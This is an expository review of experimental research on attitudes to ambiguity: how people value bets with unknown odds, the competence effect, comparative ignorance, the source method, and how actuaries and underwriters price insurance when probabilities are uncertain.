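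Summaries of this literature sometimes overstate the experimental results. Attema et al. (2018) cite Kocher and colleagues for the view that ambiguity aversion is not universal, and add that people generally seek ambiguity for losses and for unlikely gains. In the 2015 figures, however, participants as a group were neutral towards ambiguity when the chance of a loss was even, and they sought ambiguity for unlikely losses in only one of the two tasks.

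### How much small chances gain from being unknown

The size of the effect varies greatly between experiments. In *The Rich Domain of Ambiguity Explored* (2018), Li, Müller and colleagues offered 66 students in Rotterdam bets on an urn of 100 balls in up to ten colours. Students bet on one, three or five colours of their choice, and later on the remaining colours, so the judged chances of winning ranged from 10% to 90%. The prize was €500, but only one student in each of three sessions was paid for their choices.

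In another part of the experiment, the students imagined having a disease caused by one of ten viruses. They could take a treatment with a known success rate, or one that worked against only some of the viruses. A cure meant 50 more years in good health, and a failure meant one more year. The table gives the median matching probability in each task.

| Judged chance of success | Urn with unknown colours | Unknown virus |
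|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.5% | 10.5% |
| 30% | 36.5% | 30.5% |
| 50% | 46.5% | 50.5% |
| 70% | 47% | 70.5% |
| 90% | 47% | 90.5% |

With the urn, the typical student treated a one-in-ten chance as if it were better than one in three, and hardly distinguished between 50% and 90%. With the virus, the typical student was neutral at every level to within half a percentage point, the smallest gap the procedure could record. The averages for the virus still show some insensitivity (a = 0.34, against 0.81 for the urn), so a minority of students must have been far from neutral.

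Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of the uncertainty, meaning the mechanism that produces the events. The urn is artificial because the experimenters withhold facts they could provide, whereas nobody in the virus story knows the virus. The virus choices were also hypothetical, which is a reason for caution, although the students answered them more consistently. In the urn task, 25% of comparisons broke the rule that a bet with more winning colours is worth at least as much as one with fewer, compared with 14% in the virus task.

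With urns, at least, the kind of prize made no detectable difference, so the attitude seems to depend on the chance and not on whether people stand to gain money or time. In two further versions, the bet decided whether students received a fixed sum now or in eight weeks, or (hypothetically) now or in ten years. Aversion stayed between 0.13 and 0.16 and insensitivity between 0.80 and 0.83, close to the figures for a €500 prize.

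Differences between the lists probably contributed to the gap between the 34.5% here and the 12% that Kocher and colleagues found for a similar bet. In Rotterdam, the first list ran from a 0% to a 100% known chance, so an answer near the middle looked like strong ambiguity seeking for a 10% event. Kocher and colleagues ended their list at 25% to keep the neutral answer near the middle. That could have pulled answers towards neutrality, just as the longer list could have pulled them away from it. The effect has the same direction in both experiments, but neither gives a figure that can safely be applied elsewhere.

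### Thirty countries and the size of the prize

*Off the Charts* (L'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest experiment on the subject, with 2,939 students in 30 countries. It found that likelihood influenced attitudes to ambiguity, but it found almost no ambiguity seeking. Participants drew from urns of eight numbered balls. The transparent urn held each number from 1 to 8 once, while in the opaque urn some numbers could be missing and others repeated. Prizes and losses were worth up to €20 in local purchasing power, and the chances ran from one in eight to seven in eight.

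The researchers asked participants what sure amount of money each bet was worth to them, rather than matching probabilities. They subtracted the opaque urn's value from the transparent urn's and divided by the difference between the two possible payoffs. For a gain, a result of 0.10 means roughly that a person would give up ten percentage points of their chance of winning to know the odds.

Average ambiguity aversion for gains was positive in every country, at about 0.08 overall. Aversion for losses was less than half as large, and students in Nigeria were on average ambiguity seeking for losses. Both changed with the size of the chance, as insensitivity predicts. In the regressions, aversion for gains rose from about 2 percentage points when the chance was one in eight to about 15 when it was seven in eight, while aversion for losses fell from about 7 points to none over the same range.

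Under the crossover formula, insensitivity can be present without any ambiguity seeking for gains, because the reversal comes at a chance of zero when a and b are equal. An average sacrifice of 0.08 corresponds to a b of about 0.17, and the rise in aversion with the chance corresponds to an a of about the same size. These conversions are approximate because l'Haridon and colleagues measured sure amounts of money, not matching probabilities.

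| Sample | b | a | Chance below which people seek ambiguity for gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch panel, average | 0.07 | 0.58 | 44% |
| Dutch panel, ambiguity-averse group | 0.30 | 0.71 | 29% |
| Li and colleagues, urn | 0.15 | 0.81 | 41% |
| Li and colleagues, virus | 0.03 | 0.34 | 46% |
| L'Haridon and colleagues, 30 countries | 0.17 | 0.17 | Below 1% |

L'Haridon and colleagues suggest two reasons why their students did not seek ambiguity. First, the students valued the transparent and opaque urns in separate parts of the experiment. People react more strongly to ambiguity when they see a bet with known odds next to one without, so the researchers regard their figures as a lower bound. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker compared known and unknown chances directly in a Dutch population sample and found ambiguity seeking for unlikely gains. Second, the students could not choose their own winning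 number. Any general suspicion of the opaque urn would have worked against ambiguity seeking, although a pilot test found no sign of such suspicion.

The other possible reason is the size of the prize. L'Haridon and colleagues cite an experiment by Bouchouicha, Martinsson, Medhin and Vieider in which insensitivity increased with the stakes. People did not seek ambiguity for small chances of prizes like those in the 30 countries, but began to do so when the researchers doubled the prizes. This would fit the strong ambiguity seeking that Li and colleagues found with a €500 prize, though their different method could also explain it. If the effect of stakes is real, people are less cautious about ambiguous long shots at high stakes than experiments with small prizes suggest. But doubling a modest prize gives little evidence of how people behave when the prize is very large.

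Even with thousands of choices, the chance of winning explains only a small part of what individuals do. In the 30 countries, it accounted for about 5% of the variation between a person's answers for gains. Letting each person react to chances in their own way raised the figure to 19%, compared with 73% for bets with known odds. The researchers regard most of the rest as noise. Characteristics such as sex, age and field of study explained little of the differences between people, and the best model accounted for only 3% of them. The fourfold pattern is therefore an average tendency across many people and a poor guide to a particular person's next choice. L'Haridon and colleagues suspect that the pattern is more regular for familiar kinds of uncertainty than for urns.

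In this experiment, as in the work of Kocher and colleagues, participants' losses came out of money they had just received. People might treat such losses more lightly than losses from their own savings. L'Haridon and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which Etchart-Vincent and l'Haridon found no difference between the two, but that comparison can't show how people respond to losses large enough to hurt.

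### A little ambiguity and a lot

Decision makers usually have some evidence, such as a few earlier product launches or a handful of patients who took a drug, so an urn whose contents are completely unknown is an extreme case. In an experiment at a European business school, 98 students bet on the colour of balls from urns that each held 100 red and black balls. Research assistants set the number of red balls by throwing a die. They showed the students a sample of one to twelve balls, drawn with replacement, from each of ten urns, but no sample from an eleventh.

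The students bet on both red and black in each urn, so their aversion could be measured separately from their beliefs. The smaller the sample, the more they disliked the urn, and they disliked the urn without a sample most. Aversion rose with the degree of ambiguity for 73 of the 98 students and fell for 23. For 40 students, the trend went from liking urns they knew a good deal about to disliking urns they knew little about.

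The average switching point was roughly the amount of evidence in a sample of eight or nine balls, two of them red. A sample with equal numbers of both colours would need about eleven balls to reduce the uncertainty as much. These figures are less precise than they look, because each student's trend rested on only ten urns and some changes from liking to disliking could be random. But the overall relation was strong, so attitudes to a completely unknown urn exaggerate how much people dislike the partial ignorance they usually face.

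The degree of ambiguity and the size of the chance are separate influences. One founder may have a small chance with fairly well-known odds, having watched hundreds of companies in the same industry fail. Another may see an equally small chance in a market that does not yet exist. In the business-school experiment, the make-up of the urns and the size of the samples varied while the prize stayed at €20. When a sample suggested that a colour was unlikely, students on average valued a bet on it more highly than the sample justified, and the gap was larger when they knew less about the urn. So the second founder may overvalue the small chance more than the first, although students on average disliked urns more when they knew less about them. This evidence is indirect, because the value students put on a single colour reflects their beliefs about the urn as well as their attitude to ambiguity.

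### Chances far below one in ten

The lowest ambiguous chance that Kocher and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested was 10%, and in the 30 countries it was 12.5%. Any claim about a chance of 1% or one in a thousand extends these results beyond the data. The straight line can't hold all the way down to zero, because it would give value to an impossible event, which on Anna's line would be worth as much as a known 16% chance.

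Other curves fit the same choices almost equally well. Li and colleagues compared the straight line with a formula that Goldstein and Einhorn proposed in 1987:

m(p) = βp^α / (βp^α + (1 − p)^α)

Here α measures something like insensitivity and β something like aversion, except that lower values mean more of each. Unlike the line, this curve falls smoothly to zero as the chance approaches zero. For the virus task, the best-fitting line is 0.15 + 0.66p, and the best-fitting curve has α = 0.55 and β = 0.93. For small chances, the line and the curve give the following matching probabilities.

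| Judged chance | Straight line | Goldstein–Einhorn curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 22% |
| 2% | 16% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 15% | 2% |

The line and the curve agree at 10%, where there are data. At one in a thousand, the value given by the line is more than seven times the value given by the curve. Both imply ambiguity seeking there, but only because they extend a trend from larger chances. Both also describe the average answer, although the typical student in this task was neutral. People could instead ignore a chance of one in a thousand altogether, and then not knowing its exact size would hardly matter to them. Finding out which is right would take experiments with much rarer events and many more participants than the 66 students in Rotterdam.

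## Preference for familiar sources and the effect of feeling competent

In fields they know, people would often rather back their own judgment than take a lottery with known odds, which they wouldn't do if they simply disliked unknown odds. Surgeons, fund managers and founders usually bet on something they know well, whereas nobody has expertise in the contents of an urn, although the odds are just as unknown in both cases.

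### Matching a judgment with a lottery

In *Preference and Belief*, Heath and Tversky (1991) compared bets on judgment with bets on chance. In their first experiment, 55 students answered 30 general-knowledge questions, each with four possible answers, and stated their confidence from 25% (a pure guess) to 100%. A student who was 75% sure could then choose between betting on the answer being right and drawing a numbered chip from a bag of 100, which won if the number was 75 or lower. About half the students played for money, at $1.50 a win.

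The students' choices fit neither ambiguity aversion, which would have led them to prefer the lottery at every level of confidence, nor insensitivity to likelihood, which would have led them to back their own answer when their confidence was low and take the lottery when it was high.

| Stated confidence | Chose their own answer, paid students | Chose their own answer, unpaid students |
|---|---|---|
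| 25% to 50% | 29% | 22% |
| Between 50% and 75% | 42% | 43% |
| 75% to 100% | 55% | 69% |

Students also accepted worse odds. Heath and Tversky repeated the experiment with lotteries whose chance of winning was six percentage points above or below the student's stated confidence. When confidence was high, students bet on their own answer over a lottery with better odds in 70% of choices. When it was low, they chose a lottery with worse odds over their own answer in 52% of choices.

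Heath and Tversky explain this with their competence hypothesis, which holds that when two bets seem equally likely to win, people prefer the one in a field where they feel knowledgeable and avoid bets where they feel ignorant. In a quiz, however, confidence and knowledge go together, so the results could also mean that students prefer the lottery whenever they expect to lose. To rule this out, Heath and Tversky asked 108 other students open questions about the future, such as which film would win the Oscar for best picture. On that question, even someone who follows films closely may give their favourite only a 30% chance. The table shows how often students preferred their own prediction to a lottery with the same judged chance.

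| Knowledge of the field | Judged chance below 50% | Judged chance of 50% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 36% | 58% |
| High | 61% | 69% |

Students backed their own long shots in fields they knew but avoided long shots in fields they did not know. Insensitivity predicts that people will prefer unknown odds when a gain is unlikely, so feeling ignorant seems to have had a stronger effect than insensitivity in this experiment.

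Heath and Tversky also selected 23 students who rated themselves strong in politics and weak in football, or the reverse. The students predicted the winners of 20 football games and of 20 state contests in the 1988 presidential election, and gave a probability for each prediction. They then ranked sets of three bets with the same judged chance of winning: a prediction in their strong field, a prediction in their weak field and a lottery using numbered chips. They ranked the strong field first in 192 of the 345 rankings, the weak field in 79 and the lottery in 74. Ambiguity-averse students would have ranked the lottery first, because it was the only bet with known odds.

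### Credit, blame and other explanations

Heath and Tversky attribute the pattern to the credit and blame that follow a bet. A football expert can take credit for a correct prediction and call a wrong one an upset. Someone who knows nothing about football gets no credit for a lucky guess and looks ignorant when the guess is wrong. A lottery brings neither credit nor blame. People can feel credit or blame in private, although an audience may strengthen the feeling.

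The same reasoning covers Ellsberg's urn, since someone could know the mix of balls but the player does not. It also explains why people prefer to bet on the future. Heath and Tversky offered 184 people $5 for correctly guessing whether a randomly chosen share would go up or down the next day, or whether it had gone up or down the day before. The participants had no way to look up the answer, so they knew equally little about both days, but 67% preferred to guess about the next day.

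But the experiments recorded choices and prices, and did not measure credit or blame. Heath and Tversky mention the simpler possibility that people learn they generally do better in fields they understand, and keep that expectation even when the odds are equal. They also accept that failure probably embarrasses experts more than novices when experts are supposed to know all the facts. A tax adviser might therefore dislike an uncertain bet on tax law more than a layperson would, while a political forecaster, whose job is to make educated guesses, might welcome a bet on an election.

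*Information gaps for risk and ambiguity* proposes a rival model based on attention. A gamble draws attention to questions that the person cannot answer. People avoid the gamble if those questions are unpleasant to think about, and may seek it out if they are pleasant. This could explain, without appealing to credit, why a fan likes to bet on football.

### Separating the preference from the belief

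All the comparisons so far rely on the probabilities that students stated. A student who says 70% about a familiar subject but believes 80% would choose to bet on their own prediction over a 70% lottery, even without a preference for familiar subjects.

Heath and Tversky's last experiment avoided the problem by not asking for probabilities. They asked 68 students how much each of a series of $15 bets was worth to them. One bet paid if the air distance between New York and San Francisco was more than 2,500 miles, and another, priced by different students, paid if it was less. The two chances add up to 100% whatever students believe about the distance, so the average price of the two bets should be the same for familiar and unfamiliar subjects. (The aversion index b cancels beliefs in the same way.) Yet students valued bets on familiar subjects at $7.12 on average, and bets on unfamiliar ones,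 such as the distance between Beijing and Bangkok, at only $5.96.

Students valued a coin toss for $15 at $7.00, almost as much as the familiar bets, so their preference came mostly from disliking the unfamiliar subjects. When self-rated experts ranked their bets, they strongly liked their own field and only slightly disliked the other one. Both experiments found a preference for familiar subjects, but it remains unclear whether a competent person will pay much more than the fair price to back their own judgment.

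Some of the evidence for the fourfold pattern may reflect beliefs about probability rather than preferences about ambiguity, because some researchers create ambiguity by giving people an estimate and telling them how far to trust it. Heath and Tversky asked 126 people to imagine that they worked for an insurer and had put the probability of a defective product at 1%. Some read that they felt confident about the figure, and others that they felt considerable uncertainty. When asked about their next estimate, 45% of the confident group expected it to be above 1%, compared with 75% of the uncertain group. When the estimate was 90%, the uncertain group more often expected the next one to be lower. Doubt about an estimate therefore changes the estimate itself, so a person who seems to dislike an ambiguous small chance of loss may just think the loss more likely. Kocher and colleagues avoided this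 problem by letting participants choose their own colours, which gave them no reason to think any colour more likely than another.

### Ignorance by comparison

Craig Fox and Amos Tversky proposed in 1995 that people feel ignorant mainly when something reminds them of what they do not know. They asked 141 Stanford undergraduates how much they would pay for a ticket that could win $100 on a draw from a bag of 100 poker chips. One group priced a bag with 50 red and 50 black chips, a second priced a bag with an unknown mix, and a third priced both. Students who priced both bags valued the unknown one less, but the difference seemed to disappear between the groups that priced only one. Fox and Tversky concluded that ambiguity aversion comes from a comparison, either with a bet whose odds are clearer or with people who know more.

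Later tests support a weaker version of this claim. Chow and Sarin (2001), in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Paradox*, found that people paid less for unknown bets whether or not they saw a known one, but the gap was larger when they could compare the two. They call the complete disappearance of aversion fragile. A survey experiment with 270 questionnaires from students in Brasília supported Fox and Tversky's hypothesis, and *Ambiguity in Individual Choice and Market Environments* reports support for it in market outcomes. An experiment that extended Ellsberg's two-colour problem failed to confirm some of the hypothesis's predictions. The results of l'Haridon and colleagues also fit the weaker version, since their students were averse on average even though they valued the two urns separately.

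An executive's attitude to ambiguity may therefore depend on the other options under discussion. If a board compares a new market with an established product whose odds are known, the new market should seem less attractive. If the board considers the new market alone, it may hardly notice that the odds are unknown. Consulting someone who knows the market better could also make directors more cautious, even if the consultant's estimate is the same as theirs.

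### A weighting function for each source

Economists have turned these findings into a formal theory built on sources of uncertainty. In the source method, which Abdellaoui, Baillon, Placido and Wakker published in 2011, a bet that pays x if event E happens and nothing otherwise has the value

w_S(P(E)) × U(x)

Here P(E) is the person's probability for the event, U(x) is the value of the prize to them (with U(0) = 0), and w_S is a weighting function that turns the probability into a decision weight. Each source S has its own weighting function. Subjective expected utility is the special case in which w_S(p) = p for every source.

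As Li and colleagues explain, Chew and Sagi showed in 2008 that people can make Ellsberg's choices while assigning probabilities, which many theorists had thought impossible. A player can give red a probability of one half in both urns and still prefer the known urn, because the player puts more weight on one half for the known urn than for the unknown one.

Matching probabilities fit directly into this theory. If q is the matching probability of an event that the person judges to have chance p, then w_K(q) × U(x) = w_S(p) × U(x), where w_K is the weighting function for known odds. The value of the prize cancels, leaving

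m_S(p) = w_K⁻¹(w_S(p))

Each person therefore has a separate matching curve for each source, with its own aversion b and insensitivity a. Someone prefers source A to source B if their curve for A is higher at every probability. For a source that makes them feel competent, the curve can lie above the neutral line for most probabilities, which makes b negative. Li and colleagues cite Tversky and Fox's finding that basketball fans are ambiguity seeking when they bet on basketball but averse to most other sources. A single score from an urn can't capture both attitudes. Li and colleagues also report that in a 2014 comparison by Kothiyal and others, the source method predicted choices under ambiguity better than several popular alternatives.

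### What changes between investments

A survey in spring 2018 measured separate indices for four investments: the Amsterdam share index, a world share index, Bitcoin and a company that each respondent named as familiar. The 295 respondents were members of a representative Dutch panel who owned financial assets. For each investment, they gave six matching probabilities for €15 bets on how its price would move over a month. The last two columns of the table follow from the averages and the straight-line formula for matching probabilities.

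| Investment | Aversion (b) | Insensitivity (a) | Known chance worth the same as a judged 10% | Known chance worth the same as a judged 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar company | 0.16 | 0.69 | 30% | 54% |
| Amsterdam index | 0.17 | 0.83 | 35% | 48% |
| World index | 0.21 | 0.78 | 31% | 48% |
| Bitcoin | 0.17 | 0.84 | 35% | 48% |

Average ambiguity aversion was nearly the same for all four investments. It was slightly higher for the world index than for the familiar company (p = 0.009), but the differences across all four were not jointly significant (p = 0.057). Correlations between a person's aversion scores for different investments ranged from 0.62 to 0.74, so someone who disliked unknown odds on the Amsterdam index usually disliked them on Bitcoin too.

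Insensitivity depended more on the investment than aversion did. The researchers interpret insensitivity as the amount of ambiguity a person perceives, which would mean that investors perceived less ambiguity about the familiar company than about the other three investments. An individual's insensitivity scores for different investments were also less closely correlated (0.35 to 0.55) than their aversion scores. Better-educated and more financially literate investors perceived less ambiguity but were no less averse to it. A comparison group of 230 non-investors perceived more ambiguity than the investors and was equally averse.

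The insensitivity scores are noisy, however. For each investment, about a quarter of respondents gave contradictory answers, on average valuing bets on two events less than bets on one. The researchers excluded these answers when they compared perceived ambiguity. With them included, error accounted for 75% of the variation. Also, only 55% of investors could name a listed company they knew. The rest answered about Philips, so the "familiar" company was not always one the investor knew.

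Familiarity had a much weaker effect on aversion here than in Heath and Tversky's pricing experiment. Their students valued unfamiliar bets $1.16 less, which is about eight percentage points of a $15 prize, while the difference in b between the world index and the familiar company corresponds to less than three points. The gap in knowledge was probably much wider for the students. A Californian may know almost nothing about the distance from Beijing to Bangkok, but an investor knows something about both a Dutch company and world markets.

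The two effects of familiarity can work against each other when the chance is small. Feeling competent makes an ambiguous bet more attractive at any probability. But people who know a source better also distinguish more clearly between small and moderate chances, so they overvalue small ones less. In the table, people treat a judged 10% chance like a known 30% chance for the familiar company and a known 35% chance for Bitcoin. The Dutch results suggest that knowledge could make long shots less attractive, whereas Heath and Tversky's students liked long shots most in fields they knew.

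### When nobody knows the odds

Ellsberg's urn makes people feel ignorant partly because somebody else filled it. It is usually sensible to avoid a deal with someone who knows more, and people may do the same in the laboratory out of habit. *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* tested this explanation by having 418 participants in Zurich create the uncertainty for one another.

Each participant chose one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley, and that participant's "coin" landed on the symbol most of the others had chosen. Participants stated how much they valued a €4 bet on each symbol and on heads or tails from a fair coin toss, and received the bet they valued most. Nobody, including the experimenter, knew how the others would choose. In 14 of the 16 sessions, bets on the symbols were more popular than bets on the coin toss.

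Participants had no direct incentive to state their values truthfully, so in five further sessions they chose one bet and won money if it succeeded. This time, a ball came from a virtual urn that held one ball for each of the other participants' choices. Participants again favoured the bets with unknown odds.

This reversal need not mean that people like ambiguity. Participants mostly bet on the symbol they had sent to others, which suggests that they expected others to choose as they had. Someone who expects 60% of the group to pick the heart thinks a bet on it has better odds than a coin toss. In the paid sessions, the more common participants believed their symbol to be, the more likely they were to choose the urn, although they stated this belief after betting and may have adjusted it to fit. The experiment therefore shows that any aversion to ambiguity was too weak to outweigh a small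 advantage people thought they had. The result also fits the competence hypothesis, because most people feel knowledgeable about what their peers will choose.

Evidence from other designs is mixed. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker also had fellow subjects fill the urn and found no aversion. But Oechssler and Roomets found about as much aversion with their unpredictable box of nails as with an ordinary urn. *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* questions that result because telling subjects that the aim was unpredictability may have prompted them to avoid the urn. Part of the aversion probably comes from lacking information that others have, but the results differ on how much.

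### Experts in their own field

These results predict that experts will often prefer betting on their own judgment to betting on known odds they consider equally good, provided the bet is in their field and calls for an educated guess. Outside their field, they should behave more like the students in the urn experiments. The preference should weaken when they think of a better-informed rival or a well-understood alternative. Because the preference depends on how knowledgeable people feel, it can also affect someone who has read a lot about a market without learning how often ventures in it fail.

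The type of ambiguity also matters. Moore and three colleagues (2010) ran experiments that separated feeling competent from disliking ambiguity, and found that each had its own effect. In one experiment, participants preferred known odds to a bet on their own ability when the ambiguity came from chance rather than from doubt about that ability. Experts, including founders who bet on their own ability, may therefore tolerate not knowing how good they are but still dislike unpredictable events that their skill can't influence.

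Overconfidence means giving one's predictions a higher chance than they deserve. It is a mistaken belief, while the competence effect is a preference between bets that the person considers equally likely to win. The students who rated themselves experts in politics or football showed both. Lotteries with the same chances that the students had given their predictions would have won 69% of the time, compared with 64% for bets in their weak field and 60% for bets in their strong field. The students were therefore most overconfident where they felt most competent, and they also preferred those bets.

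Overconfidence and the competence effect add up. Suppose a fund manager thinks her forecast has a 70% chance of coming true, when similar forecasts come true 60% of the time, and she would still rather bet on it than on a lottery with a 75% chance of winning. Her choice lowers her chance of winning by 15 percentage points, ten from overconfidence and five from the competence effect. A record of her past forecasts could correct her overconfidence, but she might still prefer her own forecast to a lottery with better odds after learning that its chance was 60%.

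Both findings come from students who rated their own knowledge and played for small sums. Professionals who get frequent feedback may judge their chances better, but that does not mean they lose the preference for their own judgment.

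## Insurers and managers facing uncertain losses

Insurers often have to price possible losses without good data on how likely they are. The competence effect suggests that professionals might tolerate unknown odds in their own field, but Heath and Tversky expected an exception for experts who are supposed to know the facts. Actuaries, who calculate premiums from claims data, fit that description. In surveys, actuaries and underwriters (who decide whether to offer cover and at what price) ask for much higher premiums when the chance of a loss is unknown, especially for unlikely losses. Some of the increase makes business sense, so the higher premiums alone do not show that they dislike ambiguity.

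### Pricing a warranty with and without reliable odds

Robin Hogarth of the University of Chicago and Howard Kunreuther of the Wharton School ran most of the early surveys. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance* (1989), they had professional actuaries and other economically trained subjects price insurance both as customers and as companies. When a loss was unlikely, subjects disliked ambiguity in both roles, so customers would pay more for cover and companies would charge more. Subjects were more averse when they priced as companies. The aversion weakened as the loss became more likely, and customers preferred ambiguity for very likely losses, as the fourfold pattern predicts.

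For *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (1992), Hogarth and Kunreuther mailed short scenarios to the 1,165 North American members of the Casualty Actuarial Society. About 40% replied to the main scenario, and they had almost 14 years' experience on average. They imagined advising a computer manufacturer on the price of a one-year warranty for a part that cost $100 to repair. The chance of failure was 0.1%, 1% or 10%. In some versions, experts had tested the part and agreed on the chance. In others, the experts disagreed, and the actuary had the same figure as a "best estimate" but no grounds for confidence in it.

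The failures could also be independent or linked. Independent failures came from random flaws, so one breakdown was no evidence about the next. Linked failures came from the manufacturing process, so either every computer would break or none would. Each actuary priced only one combination, so no actuary compared known odds with unknown ones for this warranty.

*Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) gives the median answers for a production run of 100,000 computers as dollars of cover per dollar of premium. The table converts them into premiums per computer.

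| | 0.1% chance | 1% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected repair cost | $0.10 | $1.00 | $10.00 |
| Independent failures, known chance | $0.11 | $1.05 | $10.00 |
| Independent failures, unknown chance | $0.50 | $2.00 | $12.50 |
| Linked failures, known chance | $0.10 | $1.22 | $12.50 |
| Linked failures, unknown chance | $1.00 | $11.11 | $25.00 |

For independent failures, not knowing the odds multiplied the premium by about 4.5 at the smallest chance of loss, 1.9 at the middle one and 1.25 at the largest. For linked failures, the multiples were 10, 9 and 2. The multiples fell as the loss became more likely, but premiums were higher at every probability when the odds were unknown.

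Each median comes from only 14 to 22 actuaries, so the exact multiples are unreliable. Hogarth and Kunreuther also tested the full data, using the ratio of the expected loss to each actuary's price. Ambiguity, linkage and the probability of loss each had a clear effect on this ratio, but the researchers reported no significant interaction between these factors. The evidence that ambiguity raises premiums is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it matters less when losses are more likely.

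### Preference or good business

An insurer can have good reason to charge more for unknown odds even if it does not mind ambiguity. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a claim at 10%, another puts it at 30%, and the insurer trusts them equally. Its best estimate is 20%. If it sells two independent policies, it expects 0.4 claims, just as it would with a known 20%. But the chance of two claims is 5% instead of 4%, because both policies have a 30% chance of a claim if the second expert is right.

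The difference grows with the number of policies. With 10,000 policies and a known 20% chance, the number of claims has a standard deviation of 40 around an average of 2,000. With the two experts, the standard deviation is about 1,000. Selling more policies averages out bad luck but not a wrong estimate, so any insurer that dislikes large swings in its profits should charge extra.

This reason does not apply when the failures are linked. If all the computers break or none do, the company faces a single large bet. Under subjective expected utility, a 20% chance of losing that bet is equally bad whether 20% is a known figure or the average of two opinions, however much the company dislikes risk, so the premiums should be the same. Yet the actuaries charged more when they did not know the chance of a linked failure: the expected loss averaged 36% of their price, compared with 60% when they knew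 it. This is the best evidence in the survey that something other than ordinary caution about risk raised the prices.

A limit on insolvency risk does not explain the result either. Many insurers set premiums so that the chance of exhausting their reserves stays below a fixed level. When failures are linked, the chance of a ruinous loss equals the chance of the manufacturing flaw, so an insurer that applied the limit to its best estimate of that chance would charge the same premium in both cases. It would charge more only if it applied the limit to a more pessimistic estimate, which is itself a form of ambiguity aversion.

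Competition gives insurers another reason for caution. When several companies estimate the same unknown chance of a loss, the one that underestimates it most offers the lowest price and wins the customers, a problem economists call the winner's curse. Each company should therefore add a margin for error. But the actuaries in the survey were advising a manufacturer on its own warranty and were not bidding against anyone. They may still have applied a habit learned in a competitive market.

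It is harder to rule out that actuaries' beliefs raised their premiums. Some may have thought the true chance was above the best estimate, since Heath and Tversky found that doubt about a 1% estimate makes people expect the next estimate to be higher. But the shift in belief would have to be very large to explain the premiums fully. Kunreuther and colleagues calculate that the median premium for linked failures with an uncertain 1% chance would equal the expected loss only if the chance were 11%.

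Notes that some actuaries wrote on their questionnaires suggest a simpler process. Of the 70 who described their reasoning, 20 calculated the expected loss and gave it as their answer, and 30 calculated it and then gave a higher price without explaining why. Another 15 multiplied it by a factor for the risk, and only five used a formula based on the variance of the losses. One wrote "want 20% hedge" beside a premium of 12 cents for an expected loss of 10 cents. Another, pricing a $100,000 loss with a best estimate of 35% for its probability, charged the expected $35,000 when the odds were known and applied a 25% "conf factor" when they were unknown.

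Actuarial textbooks recommend a loading of this kind but give little guidance on its size. The mark-up may therefore be a professional rule of thumb. Kuzmics and colleagues suspected that the ordinary Ellsberg choice is also a rule of thumb. The rule also protects the people who apply it. In a follow-up interview about a linked risk with unknown odds, one actuary worried about directors, shareholders, regulators and the trade press, and was inclined to refuse the business or ask for a premium of nearly the full sum insured. The mark-up may serve managers better than shareholders, because managers can lose their jobs when an insurer fails, whereas shareholders can spread their money over many companies.

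### Underwriters and reinsurers

Underwriters set the final price, and they also mark up ambiguous risks. Kunreuther and colleagues sent questionnaires to 190 randomly chosen insurance companies and received 171 replies from 43 of them, a response rate of 19%. *Ambiguity and underwriter decision processes* (Kunreuther, Meszaros and colleagues, 1995) gives a fuller account of the survey. Underwriters priced cover against a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, an expected loss of $10,000. When the size of the loss was uncertain, it could be anything from nothing to $2 million.

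| Risk | Chance and loss known | Only the chance unknown | Only the loss uncertain | Chance unknown and loss uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed danger | $15,900 | $24,400 | $17,900 | $27,000 |
| Earthquake damage to a factory | $19,600 | $23,300 | $23,800 | $29,400 |
| Leak from an underground chemical tank | $17,500 | $27,000 | $24,400 | $32,300 |

Premiums were 54% higher for the unnamed danger and the tank when underwriters did not know the probability of a loss, but only 19% higher for the earthquake. Underwriters may have had doubts about the earthquake risk even when they were given a definite probability. Only 23 to 32 underwriters priced each risk, so the difference could also be due to chance.

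Kunreuther and colleagues point out that mark-ups for ambiguity can accumulate within a company. An underwriter may add one without realising that the actuary's recommended premium already includes one. If each adds 25%, the customer pays 56% more, which is a larger increase than either intended, so the company can appear more averse to ambiguity than any of its employees.

Reinsurers, which insure insurers against very large claims, answered a similar survey. Their implied premiums were between 26% and 69% higher when the chance of a loss was unknown. Only 123 of the 1,390 people approached (9%) gave usable answers, so the researchers also interviewed some reinsurance underwriters. The underwriters said they would probably still cover an unfamiliar risk, or one on which experts disagreed, but might charge more. They tended to refuse at any price if they suspected they were missing an important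 fact. Refusing makes commercial sense in that case, because a client who knows more than the insurer is most likely to buy cover when it is underpriced.

### One vague estimate or two conflicting ones

An insurer may lack a reliable probability because experts agree on a wide range or because each gives a different figure. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) predicted that insurers would charge more when experts gave conflicting figures than when they agreed on a range, because disagreement suggests that at least one expert is incompetent. They cite Laure Cabantous's (2007) study of French actuaries as consistent with this prediction.

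They tested the prediction in 2008 with 80 people who worked for insurers in the United States, about two-thirds of them actuaries. Participants priced a year's insurance for houses that would each suffer $100,000 of damage in a flood, hurricane or fire. Two firms that model such risks either agreed on a 1% annual chance, agreed on a range of 0.5% to 2%, or disagreed, with one confident of 0.5% and the other of 2%. Each participant saw each hazard once and each kind of estimate once. The table gives the average (geometric mean) premiums.

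| Hazard | Both firms estimate 1% | Both estimate 0.5% to 2% | One estimates 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

Cabantous and colleagues found that insurers charged 25% more when the chance of a loss was given as a range from 0.5% to 2%, and 30% more when estimates conflicted, than when the chance was known to be 1%. They conclude that insurers dislike both kinds of ambiguity. But the average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer who used the average and had no dislike of ambiguity would also charge 25% more. The researchers treated 1% as the middle because it is the geometric mean of the two figures. They tried to correct for this by subtracting the expected loss from each premium, but used $1,125 for the ambiguous cases, where a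 1.25% chance gives $1,250.

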